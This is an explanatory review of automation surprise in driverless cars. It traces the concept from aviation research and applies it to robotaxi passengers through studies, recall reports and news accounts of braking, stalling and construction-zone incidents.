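# Automation surprise in fully automated vehicles: what it is, why it arises, and what it does to passenger trust

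## What is automation surprise, and where does the idea come from?

Automation surprise is the experience of noticing that an automated system has done something unexpected or failed to do something expected. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, which found that airline pilots sometimes lost track of what their flight computers were doing and why. Researchers have since applied it to cars, and most recently to fully automated cars, where nobody inside is responsible for driving and the person surprised is a passenger.

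On a motorway near Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, passengers rode in the back of a car with a tablet that played funny animal clips. A partition hid the front seats, a screen on the partition showed the road live, and a steering wheel in front of the passenger turned by itself. When the car braked harshly, one passenger could not understand why: "I didn't see any car in front." Another passenger on the same route saw a clear road ahead, thought the car only needed to hold its speed, and felt slightly in danger when it suddenly slowed down.

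Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, collected both accounts from a group of 20 people. The participants rode in a Wizard of Oz vehicle, which a hidden human drove while they imagined, at the researchers' request, that it was highly automated. The researchers had scripted a sudden deceleration near a speed camera, which may or may not be the braking the first passenger meant. Real automation also produces similar moments. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes vehicles from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, braking hard for no clear reason with test drivers aboard.

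### What surprised the pilots

A modern airliner's automation can control nearly all of a normal flight. The crew enters a route into a flight management computer and chooses modes, the settings that determine the automation's target and method (for example, holding an altitude or following a programmed descent). Modes can change during the flight, and much of the trouble with automation began with these changes.

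Nadine Sarter and David Woods, two researchers on human-machine systems, studied how pilots coped with cockpit automation through conversations, surveys, incident reports and simulator flights. They set out the idea of automation surprise with Charles Billings in a 1997 handbook chapter. Woods and Sarter (1998) developed the idea in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA, and gathered the questions that pilots ask when they describe such incidents. The best known is "What is it doing now?" Others are "How did I get into this mode?" and "Why did it do this?", and one pilot complained that changes creep in unless you stare at the thing. In typical cases, an aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun to descend, or climbed or descended through its target altitude without levelling off.

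According to Woods and Sarter, the surprise comes late in a sequence that begins with a mismatch between what the crew believes the automation will do and what its settings will make it do. A pilot may have made an entry that has different effects in different modes, or the automation may have changed mode without a direct command because its internal logic combined an earlier entry with conditions the sensors detected. Woods and Sarter call the second case an indirect mode change. Since nobody has just pressed a button, the crew has no particular reason to check the mode. The displays show information about the new state, but crews generally discover the mismatch only when the aircraft does something odd, and by then they may not have enough time to recover.

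Woods and Sarter concluded that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions occur together: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next is weak. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why, and is the source of their expectations. Woods and Sarter saw incidents as breakdowns in coordination between the human and the system, and so as a problem for design as much as for training. They resisted the usual explanations that the pilot had erred or that the aircraft had too much automation. They also found that designers tended to respond that the system had performed as designed and the human had been erratic.

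Incident reports support much of this. For *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched the reports that airline crews had filed in 2012 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American database, and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the pilots. In 73% of these, the aircraft's behaviour surprised them. Another 15% involved the automatic flight system itself, such as an autopilot that disconnected, and 12% involved its interface, such as route data that vanished from the computer. In 64% of all cases, the aircraft's speed or position had already changed substantially before the crew noticed, which is the strongest evidence here for the argument about feedback.

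Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases, and in 66% of those it was something the pilots had done. In nearly three quarters of the cases the pilots triggered, they were responding to something else, most often an instruction from air traffic control. Pilots choose which events to report, so these percentages may not hold for unreported surprises.

Most automation surprises in aviation are harmless. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found an average of about three surprises per pilot per year, rarely with serious consequences. Using the same survey, de Boer and Dekker (2017) reported in *Models of Automation Surprise* that 90% of surprises did not lead to an undesired aircraft state. One pilot described an aircraft that turned back towards an earlier waypoint after the crew had programmed a new approach. The pilot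 knew exactly why it did this but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. This case matters for cars because it shows that people can understand an automated system well and still be surprised by it.

### A surprise that someone notices

Sidney Dekker wrote a widely used definition of automation surprise in 2009 for the Dutch investigation of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737 that crashed near Schiphol airport that year. In his definition, as quoted in *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018), the automation does something "without immediately preceding crew input related to the automation's action", and the action is inconsistent with what the crew expects.

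In Dekker's sense, an automation surprise can be under way before any pilot is aware of it. This is an odd use of "surprise" in ordinary English, but it is reasonable in an accident inquiry, where the investigator wants to date the moment when the crew's understanding stopped matching what the aircraft was doing.

Oliver Carsten and Marieke Martens, who study how people use automated cars, define the term more narrowly. For driving, they use it primarily for situations in which the driver notices that the car's action does not fit the expectation. Two examples from the Eindhoven study show how the definitions differ. One participant remarked that while watching a video you do not notice the car moving from lane to lane. If that person had expected the car to stay in its lane, this would be a surprise under Dekker's definition but not under Carsten and Martens's. Another participant looked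 up, realised that the car was somewhere new, and felt overwhelmed at having been so disengaged. This was a surprise under both definitions, but under the narrower one it began only when the passenger looked up.

The narrower definition suits passengers better, since an event they don't notice can hardly reduce their comfort or trust. But it also makes the number of surprises on a ride depend on how much attention the passenger pays, so the same braking can surprise one passenger and not another. Dong and colleagues found that their participants spent anywhere from 0.4% to 66% of a ride looking around.

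Dekker's other condition, that no related command came just before, rules out few actions in a driverless car. A pilot instructs the automation throughout the flight, so the condition separates actions that followed an instruction from those that didn't. A passenger enters a destination and then gives hardly any instructions, so almost everything the vehicle does meets the condition. Whether an action is surprising then depends only on what the passenger expected.

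### Two types of surprise and four qualities of an interface

Carsten and Martens divide automation surprises in cars into two types.

The absence of an expected action is the milder type. Their examples are a car that does not speed up when the limit rises, or does not drive off after a standstill when the car in front starts moving. They describe the driver as surprised, but with no apparent safety risk or stress. In a driverless example, one of the Eindhoven participants noticed that the car ahead was rather slow and expected their own car to overtake it, but it did not.

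An unexpected action is the more serious type of surprise, and Carsten and Martens link it to arousal and stress. One example is braking on an empty road. *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026) reports another, in which the car drove through the cones and sped up.

The division between unexpected actions and omitted expected actions mixes two questions, whether the vehicle acted or failed to act and whether the result was alarming. Carsten and Martens list a car that does not slow down as it approaches a traffic light among their examples of unexpected actions. Strictly speaking, that is an omission, and they evidently classed it as an action because it is frightening. For passengers, it is better to keep the two questions separate, because an omission can also be alarming, as when a robotaxi fails to brake for a queue of traffic.

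Surprise can also be pleasant, as when a car gets through a junction that its occupant thought it couldn't handle. Carsten and Martens mention this possibility but set it aside because their concern is safety. It deserves more attention where the person has no driving task, since passengers also learn something about what the vehicle can do from pleasant surprises.

Carsten and Martens say an in-vehicle interface should have four qualities to keep surprises few. They take these qualities from research on people and robots working together. They use "interface" to mean everything through which vehicle and human communicate, including the way the car moves. Dong and colleagues later recast three of the qualities as things a passenger experiences.

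| Quality | For a driver who may take over | For a passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The driver can detect the system's status, such as its mode and whether it receives the information it needs | The passenger can detect and understand what the vehicle is doing and is about to do |
| Predictability | The driver understands the system well enough to plan his or her own actions around it | The passenger can anticipate the vehicle's actions and adjust expectations to them |
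| Timeliness | Information arrives early enough for the driver to act properly | The passenger can understand, and react, in time |
| Directability | Driver and system can influence each other to get the best joint result | Dropped from the study: the passengers had no way to influence the car |

In the opening ride, the braking was observable because the passenger felt it, but the reason for it was not. Nothing on the screen or the road let the passenger predict the braking, no explanation arrived in time, and there was no pedal to press. An interface can be good on one of these counts and poor on another. For example, a message that says "braking for debris" two seconds after the jolt makes the reason observable but comes too late to prevent the surprise.

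### What automation surprise is not

Several neighbouring phenomena go by the same name in casual use, and some of them do so in the research literature.

Startle is a fast bodily reflex to a sudden stimulus, and it needs no expectation about the automation. *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018), a study for the European Aviation Safety Agency, names both startle and surprise as effects that can harm a pilot's performance. If a tyre bursts on a lorry in the next lane, the bang will startle a passenger whatever the car does. If a robotaxi drives smoothly past the passenger's own street, the passenger is surprised but not startled. Harsh braking on an empty road tends to cause both within about a second, so a jump in heart rate at that moment cannot alone show which has occurred.

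Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in, or about what it can do in that mode. Trippe and Mauro note that writers on aviation have used "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" as labels for the same class of problem. The two are still worth separating, because a pilot can be confused about the mode for ten minutes without feeling anything unusual, and is surprised only when the aircraft's behaviour exposes the mistake. A robotaxi passenger does not select driving modes and so has less to be confused about, which makes mode confusion a much less useful explanation there than in the cockpit.

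Automation surprise also differs from system failure. In many of the reports that Trippe and Mauro read, the automation had done exactly what it was programmed to do. They could trace only about a quarter of the surprises to the automatic flight system or other equipment. A failure can also occur without surprise, as when a sensor fails, a backup takes over and the people on board never find out. Researchers disagree about whether a surprise without a failure should count as someone's error or as a normal part of using automation.

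Automation surprise differs from surprise at an event on the road. If a child runs out from between parked cars and the vehicle stops, as the passenger would have wanted, the child's appearance surprises and probably frightens the passenger, but the automation has done what one would expect. The two are easy to confuse in an experiment, because a sudden event outside and an unexpected reaction by the vehicle usually happen together, and a passenger who says "that surprised me" may mean either.

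Automation surprise can also involve parts of the system that have nothing to do with driving. In *Beyond Overt Reactions*, Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) had 30 people play a word game in a simulated fully automated car while the in-car assistant made errors unrelated to the driving. It played music by the wrong artist, added an unexpected delivery fee to a food order, or showed an alert for an object that was not there. The researchers planned for three responses to these unexpected events: surprise if the reason soon became clear, confusion if it did not, and frustration if the system also blocked what the person was trying to do. Under the definition used by Carsten and Martens, all three begin as automation surprises. They differ in what happens next, especially in whether the person succeeds at sensemaking, the effort to work out what the vehicle is doing and why.

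### From driver to passenger

How much of this applies to a driverless car depends on what the person in it still has to do. The car industry classifies this using a scale published by SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the human watches the road the whole time. At Level 3, the human may look away but has to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, no human has to take over, but the car drives itself only within set limits, such as a particular area or type of weather. Level 5 removes those limits. A robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle that carries paying passengers with no driver on board. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) reports that the leading services have largely reached Level 4, but that heavy traffic and bad weather still constrain them and Level 5 remains a long way off.

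The limits of Level 4 create an event that earlier cars did not have, in which the vehicle has to bring itself to a stop because it cannot rely on anyone to take over. This happens when it reaches the edge of the conditions it can handle or develops a fault. The SAE term for the result is a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the vehicle and the problem, it may pull over to the roadside or stop in its lane. An engineer would regard this as the safety design working, but to a passenger it can look much like a mistake, because the cause may lie in a sensor or computer rather than in anything on the road.

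Carsten and Martens wrote mainly about drivers who may have to take over. Even at Level 4, they largely consider a private car whose owner takes the wheel at the motorway exit, so much of their advice on preventing surprise concerns warnings and countdowns before a handover. They discuss Level 4 public transport only briefly, arguing that passengers should have no role beyond being passengers and need no information about the vehicle's technical capabilities. They point out that nobody boarding a bus asks to see the driver's licence. Their definitions and types of surprise can still apply to passengers, but their reasons for caring about surprise need some revision.

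A driver's surprise is dangerous because the driver may react too late or too abruptly. A passenger has no duty to react or to watch, and is free to sleep when a pilot or a Level 2 driver would be failing at the job by doing so. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) begins with Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep while riding home through Los Angeles late at night and next remembers firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. The chance to sleep, read or watch videos is one of the main attractions of a fully automated vehicle, but a passenger engaged in these non-driving activities may meet an unexpected manoeuvre without having seen anything that led up to it.

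Airline crews train intensively on each type of aircraft, although training managers told Woods and Sarter that there was more to learn than time to teach it. Robotaxi passengers get no comparable training. Dong and colleagues suggest that passengers rely on habit and on what they can see and feel, whereas pilots have formal technical knowledge. They offer this as speculation, since their study included no pilots, but it fits what their participants said about judging the car by the traffic ahead, the push of the brakes, and what they would have done themselves.

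Passengers also have less control, though not all of them experience this as a loss. Deng and He interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities. Some were anxious about having less control, while others thought the vehicles were safer than human drivers because they were cautious and obeyed the law. Several felt a greater sense of agency, partly because there was no driver and the car felt like their own space. All 18 were in their twenties or slightly younger, so older passengers may well see it differently. The freedom they valued was limited to the cabin, and a passenger still has few ways to overrule the car when it brakes for no visible reason.

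Carsten and Martens argue that as automation becomes more reliable, surprises will become rarer but each one will have a stronger effect. This prediction is especially relevant to passengers, but it comes from a conceptual model without data behind it, and the reasoning partly concerns drivers who have stopped paying attention and must suddenly act. Passengers do not have to act. On an ordinary ride, a surprise puts at risk their comfort and their willingness to ride again.

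Carsten and Martens define comfort as a subjective feeling of pleasantness during the ride, in the absence of physical and psychological stress. A jolt from the brakes can spoil it, but so can wondering whether the car has gone wrong, even when the ride is smooth.

Trust is harder to define. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a survey of the concept, identifies John Lee and Katrina See's definition as the most widely adopted. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Carsten and Martens instead define it as confidence that the system will act as the driver expects, with some benefit to the driver. Under their definition, a surprise counts against trust almost by definition, which leaves little to test about whether surprise damages trust. It is more useful to think of trust as willingness to rely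 on the vehicle while being vulnerable to what it does. A passenger can then be thoroughly surprised by a car and still trust it enough to book it again the next day without hesitation.

The 2023 survey urges researchers and developers to stop aiming for the highest possible trust and to aim instead for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the vehicle is. A passenger who trusts a car less after a surprise may therefore be no worse off. If they had believed that the car could handle any road in any weather, their lower trust is probably more accurate.

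## What do driverless vehicles do that surprises their passengers?

Most surprises passengers describe are undramatic. The vehicle stops, waits or crawls where a person would have driven on. Passengers also report hard braking with nothing ahead, lane changes and routes that make no sense to them, and pickups and drop-offs in the wrong place. A few have been in a robotaxi when it drove into a closed or dangerous part of the road.

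### Seventeen situations from real rides

*Exploration of Smart Infrastructure for Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiegand, 2020) describes an early attempt to catalogue surprising behaviour by driverless vehicles. Wiegand and three colleagues wanted to know how people react when an automated car drives strangely. The simulator studies they reviewed had mostly used invented scenarios, so they searched Google and YouTube for real ones, using phrases such as "Waymo annoying" and "autonomous driving strange". From the videos, blogs and news articles they found, they built 17 situations for a driving simulator.

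The table groups the situations by what the car does. The last column labels them using Carsten and Martens's two types of surprise, an unexpected action and the absence of an expected one. The Munich group did not use these types.

| What the car does | Situations in the simulator | Type of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Stops or waits at a junction | Stops abruptly partway through a right turn (one version with a 5-second wait, another with 20 seconds); waits a long time to turn left; stops in the middle of the junction during a left turn; stops for a traffic light the passenger cannot see; stops at a green light; stops well short of a green light | Unexpected action, then a missing one |
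| Reacts to a pedestrian | Hesitates to turn right because someone is standing across the road; creeps and stops at a crossing while a pedestrian stays on the pavement; stops suddenly, some time before a child crosses | Unexpected action, then a missing one |
| Drives very slowly | Slows down for a while past parked vehicles; slows down for a while with no parked vehicles nearby | Unexpected action, then a missing one |
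| Drives roughly | Brakes strongly and takes turns fast; repeatedly speeds up behind another vehicle and drops back; gets too close to the vehicle in front | Unexpected action |
| Changes lane | Moves into the left lane unnecessarily | Unexpected action |
| Does not overtake | Stays behind a slow lorry although the road ahead is clear | Missing action |

The group then had 26 people sit in the driver's seat of a simulated Level 5 car and watch it drive. Each person went through all 17 situations, thought aloud, and pressed a button when they wanted an explanation, though they never received one.

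A stop is hard to classify because it changes type as it goes on. The braking is an unexpected action, but twenty seconds later the surprise is that the car still hasn't moved. In the two versions of the interrupted right turn, fewer than half of the participants asked for an explanation when the car waited 5 seconds, and at least half did when it waited 20. The longer wait also gave them more time to press the button, which may account for some of the difference, but the result still suggests that a missing action soon becomes more than a mild surprise.

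The participants made 2,499 statements, which the researchers sorted into 37 themes and six categories.

| Category | Statements | Most common theme |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion and evaluation | 916 | Dissatisfaction with the driving (265) |
| Interpretation and reason | 527 | Looking for a cause in the surroundings or other traffic (252) |
| Capability of the car | 475 | Comparison with one's own driving (180) |
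| Interaction | 237 | Wish to step in or change the driving (154) |
| Positive emotion and evaluation | 187 | Satisfaction with the driving (82) |
| Prediction | 157 | Confusion about what the car would do next (60) |

Complaints outnumbered praise by about five to one, as might be expected in a study of annoying rides. Participants complained about danger, but they also felt impatient, and some were embarrassed to be holding up other traffic. The praise came mainly in two situations, the pedestrian at the crossing and the child, where participants thought they understood what the car was doing. Some admitted that they would not have noticed the child themselves.

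The catalogue has gaps that matter for robotaxis. Wiegand and colleagues left out parking, boarding, and every case in which the car clearly broke traffic rules. Some of their accounts came from people outside the car, such as a driver who nearly hit a Waymo minivan when it stopped partway through a turn, and the researchers had to guess at details these accounts omitted.

Robotaxi passengers have since filled many of the gaps. In the United States, they have reported sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes, according to *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026). The most detailed accounts come from China. Deng and He interviewed 18 users and also took 22 rides themselves between October 2025 and January 2026, keeping diaries of moments that felt surprising or confusing. Their interviewees had taken between one ride and more than a hundred, nearly all of them with Apollo Go, the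 robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

### Hard braking

A robotaxi passenger in Wuhan told Deng and He that the car braked hard all the time when other drivers overtook or changed lanes. She could see what it was braking for, and she thought the car did this because it followed the traffic rules more strictly than the drivers around it.

The evidence that braking can be violent comes from test drivers, who sit behind the wheel to monitor vehicles that are not yet ready to run without them. In August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch reported on injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator. Drawing on that reporting, SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that sudden braking and swerving by vehicles from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, caused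 at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025. *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (Estrada, 2026) lists sprains, back pain and whiplash, and notes that some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots.

One Waymo braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. Another seemed to reverse unexpectedly, and the fast-moving steering wheel caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 their vehicles were still braking too hard, at almost any speed, when the system wrongly detected something on the road. One employee described the entire system shutting down, which caused extremely abrupt braking even at high speed.

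Braking may feel the same to a passenger looking at a phone whether the vehicle is braking for children or for something it has falsely detected. Only the second is a mistake, but both are unexpected until the passenger looks up.

It is hard to know how often paying passengers experience braking like this. Estrada reports that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, tested in new cities and drove more miles. SlashGear points out that Zoox reports accidents to the workplace regulator only when they involve employees, so these records would not include the same jolt to a passenger. Zoox recalled its vehicles in 2025 after a federal investigation into abrupt braking and says it has fixed that defect.

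### Waiting, crawling and refusing to move

One of Deng and He's interviewees was in a robotaxi that reached a turn just as another robotaxi arrived from the opposite side. Neither moved for ten or twenty minutes. The screen kept showing a message that there was a car ahead, and he guessed that the other car was showing the same one. Two human drivers would probably have settled this with a wave. On another ride, his car encountered a bag inflated by the wind, switched on its hazard lights and stopped in the middle of the road.

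A second passenger recalled a robotaxi that let everyone else go first and stood still for more than 30 minutes. A third complained that other drivers took advantage of this caution by cutting in, which slowed the car even more. He said nobody in a hurry would choose a robotaxi.

In the worst of these experiences, the first author noticed during a ride that the car was driving far too slowly, panicked, and wanted to stop it and get out. The cabin had no clearly visible emergency button. The author eventually found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and a remote safety driver then took over and stopped the car. Nobody explained the incident then or later. The slow driving was largely a missing action, since the car failed to maintain a normal speed.

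### Lane changes and odd routes

Robotaxis have a reputation for caution, so an aggressive manoeuvre can shock passengers. One of Deng and He's interviewees had expected the car to be conservative and well behaved. When it suddenly cut in, he felt something must have gone wrong.

An unnecessary lane change can also leave passengers waiting for an explanation. In the Munich simulator, fewer than half of the participants asked about the lane change, but four of the requests came after the car had resumed normal driving. Wiegand suggests that these people were still expecting something to happen to explain it.

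Odd routes often result from obeying the law. One Chinese passenger described a robotaxi that drove perhaps another kilometre to make a legal U-turn, where an ordinary taxi would have turned across a solid line. He didn't think it was wrong to follow the rules, but he had to wait longer because of it.

Sometimes a driverless car fails to follow a route to its destination at all. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) describes a man with a flight to catch whose Waymo drove in circles when he had expected it to go straight to his destination. He could talk to customer service, but his video shows that they could do little to stop the car, and he was almost late for his flight. The circling was unexpected, but his main problem was that the car failed to do what he needed, since it would neither continue the journey nor let him out.

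### The wrong place to get in or out

Some surprises happen before the ride. Many robotaxis use fixed pickup points, and one of Deng and He's interviewees said that a car will drive past anyone who is not standing at the exact spot, so passengers end up jogging after it. Wiegand and colleagues had found a similar case in their search, in which a vehicle repeatedly moved away as its passengers walked up to it, but they excluded it because the ride had not started.

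The car may also stop in the wrong place. One passenger's car stopped about 50 metres too far along when it collected him and 30 to 50 metres too far when it dropped him off, a bigger error than he had expected. Another passenger's car stopped in the second lane from the right and blocked the traffic behind. It let him out beside guardrails that ran for 200 metres in both directions, so he had to walk along the road with cars passing next to him. He had chosen the spot in the app, but the map did not show the guardrails. He would have asked a human driver to go a little further.

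Passengers of Pony.ai, another Chinese service, can move the pickup point forwards or backwards by dragging it on their phones. When Deng and He tried this, they found it hard to tell how distance on the screen corresponded to distance on the street.

A driverless car can also surprise passengers when it sets off. On one ride, the car repeatedly reminded a researcher to fasten the seat belt and then started moving before the belt was on. Other robotaxis would not start until the passenger had buckled up, and one interviewee had taken this as a sign that the service was safe.

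### Closed and dangerous roads

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancé were taking a Waymo back to San Francisco along Highway 101 when, about five minutes into the ride, it came to a construction zone. Signs, lights and cones were in plain view, so the couple had good reason to expect the car to keep out. It began to merge into other lanes, but then drove through the cones and accelerated. A highway patrol car chased it, and Slade told reporters that they could hear shouts of "Stop Waymo."

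The couple feared for their lives. They stayed in the car until it left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. Slade took an Uber home that night. He later told Johns that he had used Waymo only once since.

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Slade's car was probably one of them. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A passenger could hardly have guessed that a car that seemed reckless might have been steering clear of something else.

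In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that the authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving after those events and again after the ones in May. It then recalled 3,871 driving systems. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

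Waymo said publicly that it had "identified an area of improvement" in how its cars performed around freeway construction zones (Quartz, 2026). One rider who had thought they would die received three free rides, according to *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026).

Floods had led to another recall a month earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, a Waymo might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane. A letter from NHTSA (2026) gives the number of affected systems as 3,791. A passenger would see the car slow down, as expected, but then continue into the water. Unlike driving through the cones, this would surprise the passenger because the car failed to do something expected.

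In July 2026, Zoox also recalled all its vehicles after one had trouble with heavy smoke from a fire. Software updates do not always fix such problems, and *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) gives some of Waymo's faults as examples.

### Stopping with passengers inside

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. As they tried to go home, Waymo's robotaxis blocked intersections, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) retells the New York Times's account of Rose Peterson, who was inside one of the cars that drove over fireworks.

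Peterson's car drove over fireworks in the road, when anyone would expect it to wait or go round them. It began to smell as if it was on fire, then stalled at the next intersection. Stopping may well have been the safest thing to do by then, but it left her in a car that smelled of burning. She said the people inside were "in absolute shock". Waymo calls such moments "edge cases", meaning rare situations outside what the system normally handles. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes them as situations for which the vehicles have no script.

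A passenger can also learn of a fault while the car keeps driving as usual. On her second robotaxi ride, one of Deng and He's interviewees saw the words "sensor lost" on the dashboard and had no idea what they meant. She said a more nervous person might have found this quite scary.

### What riders liked

The passengers who described these episodes to Deng and He also liked much about the cars, often the same habits that had surprised them. They valued riding without a driver who might look at a phone, lose their temper or take a detour to raise the fare. They could see the route before they confirmed the ride and follow it on the screen. One liked being able to zoom in on the car's map and see roadworks marked on it.

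Passengers disagreed most about the cars' caution. One woman had been in ride-hailing cars whose drivers sped, overtook and rushed through yellow lights, especially late at night, so she found a slow robotaxi reassuring even if the journey took longer. The man who said that nobody in a hurry would choose a robotaxi also praised it for following the rules and responding calmly when other drivers cut in. Another passenger wanted the car to bend the rules slightly when it was safe. Making the cars drive more assertively to please him would probably unsettle some of the others, including the man who was shocked when his car cut in.

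### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows what driverless vehicles do that surprises their passengers, although the number of rides is fairly well documented. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, its busiest month in the state so far, according to state regulator data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). By then Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Apollo Go had given 17 million rides by November 2025.

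Dividing the incidents by the rides does not show how often passengers are surprised. At September's pace of rides, the seven cars that entered construction lanes on 18 May would come to about one for every 7,300 rides that day. But Waymo did not state in its filing how many of the seven had anyone inside, and Hubbard reports that nearly half the miles its cars drive in California carry no passenger. The figure also covers only one fault on one bad day.

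Most surprises leave no record. Recalls cover safety defects, and news stories favour dramatic events, especially those caught on video. Nobody files a report when a car waits too long at a green light or stops 40 metres past the right door. Interviews pick up these smaller events, but they don't show how often they happen either. Deng and He had at least one frightening ride in 22, but they deliberately chose varied roads, traffic and weather, and 22 rides are too few to generalise from.

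The growing list of incidents doesn't show that individual rides have become more surprising. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* quotes a Carnegie Mellon University expert who expects companies to find more edge cases as they expand. The number of reports could therefore rise even if each ride became less likely to produce one. To estimate how often passengers are surprised, researchers would have to survey a representative sample of them after their rides, including the many rides on which nothing newsworthy happened.

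## Why do passengers fail to anticipate the vehicle's actions?

Passengers often fail to anticipate what a driverless vehicle will do because they lack the information it acts on. They do not control its driving, they are often looking at something else, and its sensors detect things passengers cannot see. Passengers who watch the road can still predict wrongly because they tend to expect the vehicle to drive as a person would.

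### The body gets no advance signal

When people move, the brain uses a copy of its own command to the muscles, called an efference copy, to predict what the movement will feel like. The balance organs of the inner ear respond the same way whether people move themselves or something else moves them, so the brain needs the prediction to tell the two apart. *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception* describes supporting evidence from alert primates. The nerve fibres that carry signals from the inner ear responded identically to both kinds of head movement, but cells further along, in the vestibular nuclei, responded less when the animals moved their own heads.

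A driver who brakes moves only a leg, but has learned from experience what the car will do next. Östh, Eliasson and colleagues (2014), in *A method to model anticipatory postural control in driver braking events*, measured the effect of this anticipation in eleven men who sat in the driver's seat during emergency stops from 70 km/h. Their heads moved forward by an average of 35 mm when they braked themselves and 98 mm when the car braked equally hard on its own.

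Östh and colleagues then tried to reproduce the difference in a computer model of the human body. With reflexes alone, the model's head moved forward by 99 mm during steady braking. Making the muscles tenser throughout did not help, but a bracing response that began 0.05 seconds before the deceleration cut the movement to 44 mm. The simulated driver pressed the pedal equally hard each time, so pushing against it cannot explain the reduction. Because the researchers chose the strength of the bracing response to match the volunteers' muscle activity, the model shows only that anticipation could explain the difference.

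These people were in the driver's seat. In laboratory sled tests that simulated mild frontal impacts, volunteers who did not know an impact was coming tensed their neck muscles later and their heads moved more, according to *Estimating the Effects of Awareness on Neck-Muscle Loading in Frontal Impacts*.

Santos-Cuadros, Fuentes del Toro and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Electromyography Study Using a Low-Cost System*, put 18 volunteers in a small autonomous bus that braked suddenly from 15 km/h, once without warning and once with a warning sound. They measured activity in the trapezius, a muscle that helps to hold the head back. In men, activity just after the bus stopped was about twice as high with the warning as without it, but in women it was about a fifth lower. High activity may mean that someone is bracing well or that the muscle is under strain. The study did not analyse how far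 the volunteers' heads moved, so it is unclear whom the warning helped.

Passengers in ordinary taxis and buses also issue no motor command, so its absence cannot fully explain automation surprise. People can also predict motion from the view ahead, a regular pattern they have learned, or an artificial signal. *Computational Model of Motion Sickness* lists these as sources of the predictions that seem to reduce motion sickness. A passenger looking at a phone loses the view ahead.

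### Passengers look at other things

*Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a review of research on drivers, which found that they take up other tasks, both in simulators and on real roads, because supervising automation is passive, monotonous and boring. Passengers have even less reason to watch. *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving* (Peng, 2024) assumes that their freedom to do other things makes the vehicle's manoeuvres hard to predict.

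The interviews from the motorway rides near Eindhoven support that premise. One of the passengers who watched animal videos told Dong and colleagues that they hadn't really looked up, and so "didn't really have to predict anything". Another looked up when the car moved suddenly, such as when it braked, and so first noticed the car's action when it was too late to anticipate it.

Few passengers ignore the road completely. *When2Talk* (2026) cites research in which people interrupted other activities to check the road and their gaze varied with the driving situation. In the Eindhoven study, passengers glanced up for less than three seconds at a time, between 4 and 88 times per ride. Each person rode the route twice, and those who looked around a lot on one ride generally did so on the other (a correlation of 0.84 for time spent looking around and 0.55 for the number of short glances). How much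 a passenger watches the road therefore seems to be partly a personal habit.

A glance may not be enough, though. Dong and colleagues suspect that some of their passengers looked without taking in what they saw. Even pilots, whose job includes monitoring, miss things. In the pilot reports that Trippe and Mauro analysed, air traffic controllers noticed the problem before the pilots, or at the same moment, in 20% of cases.

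Passengers who fall asleep receive no information. Emergency services in Austin, Texas, call them "sleepers" and recorded 99 calls about them during Waymo's first nine months in the city, according to Insurance Journal's *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (2026). One passenger, Ditto Kasendar, woke to find firefighters opening the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. A remote assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers before calling 911.

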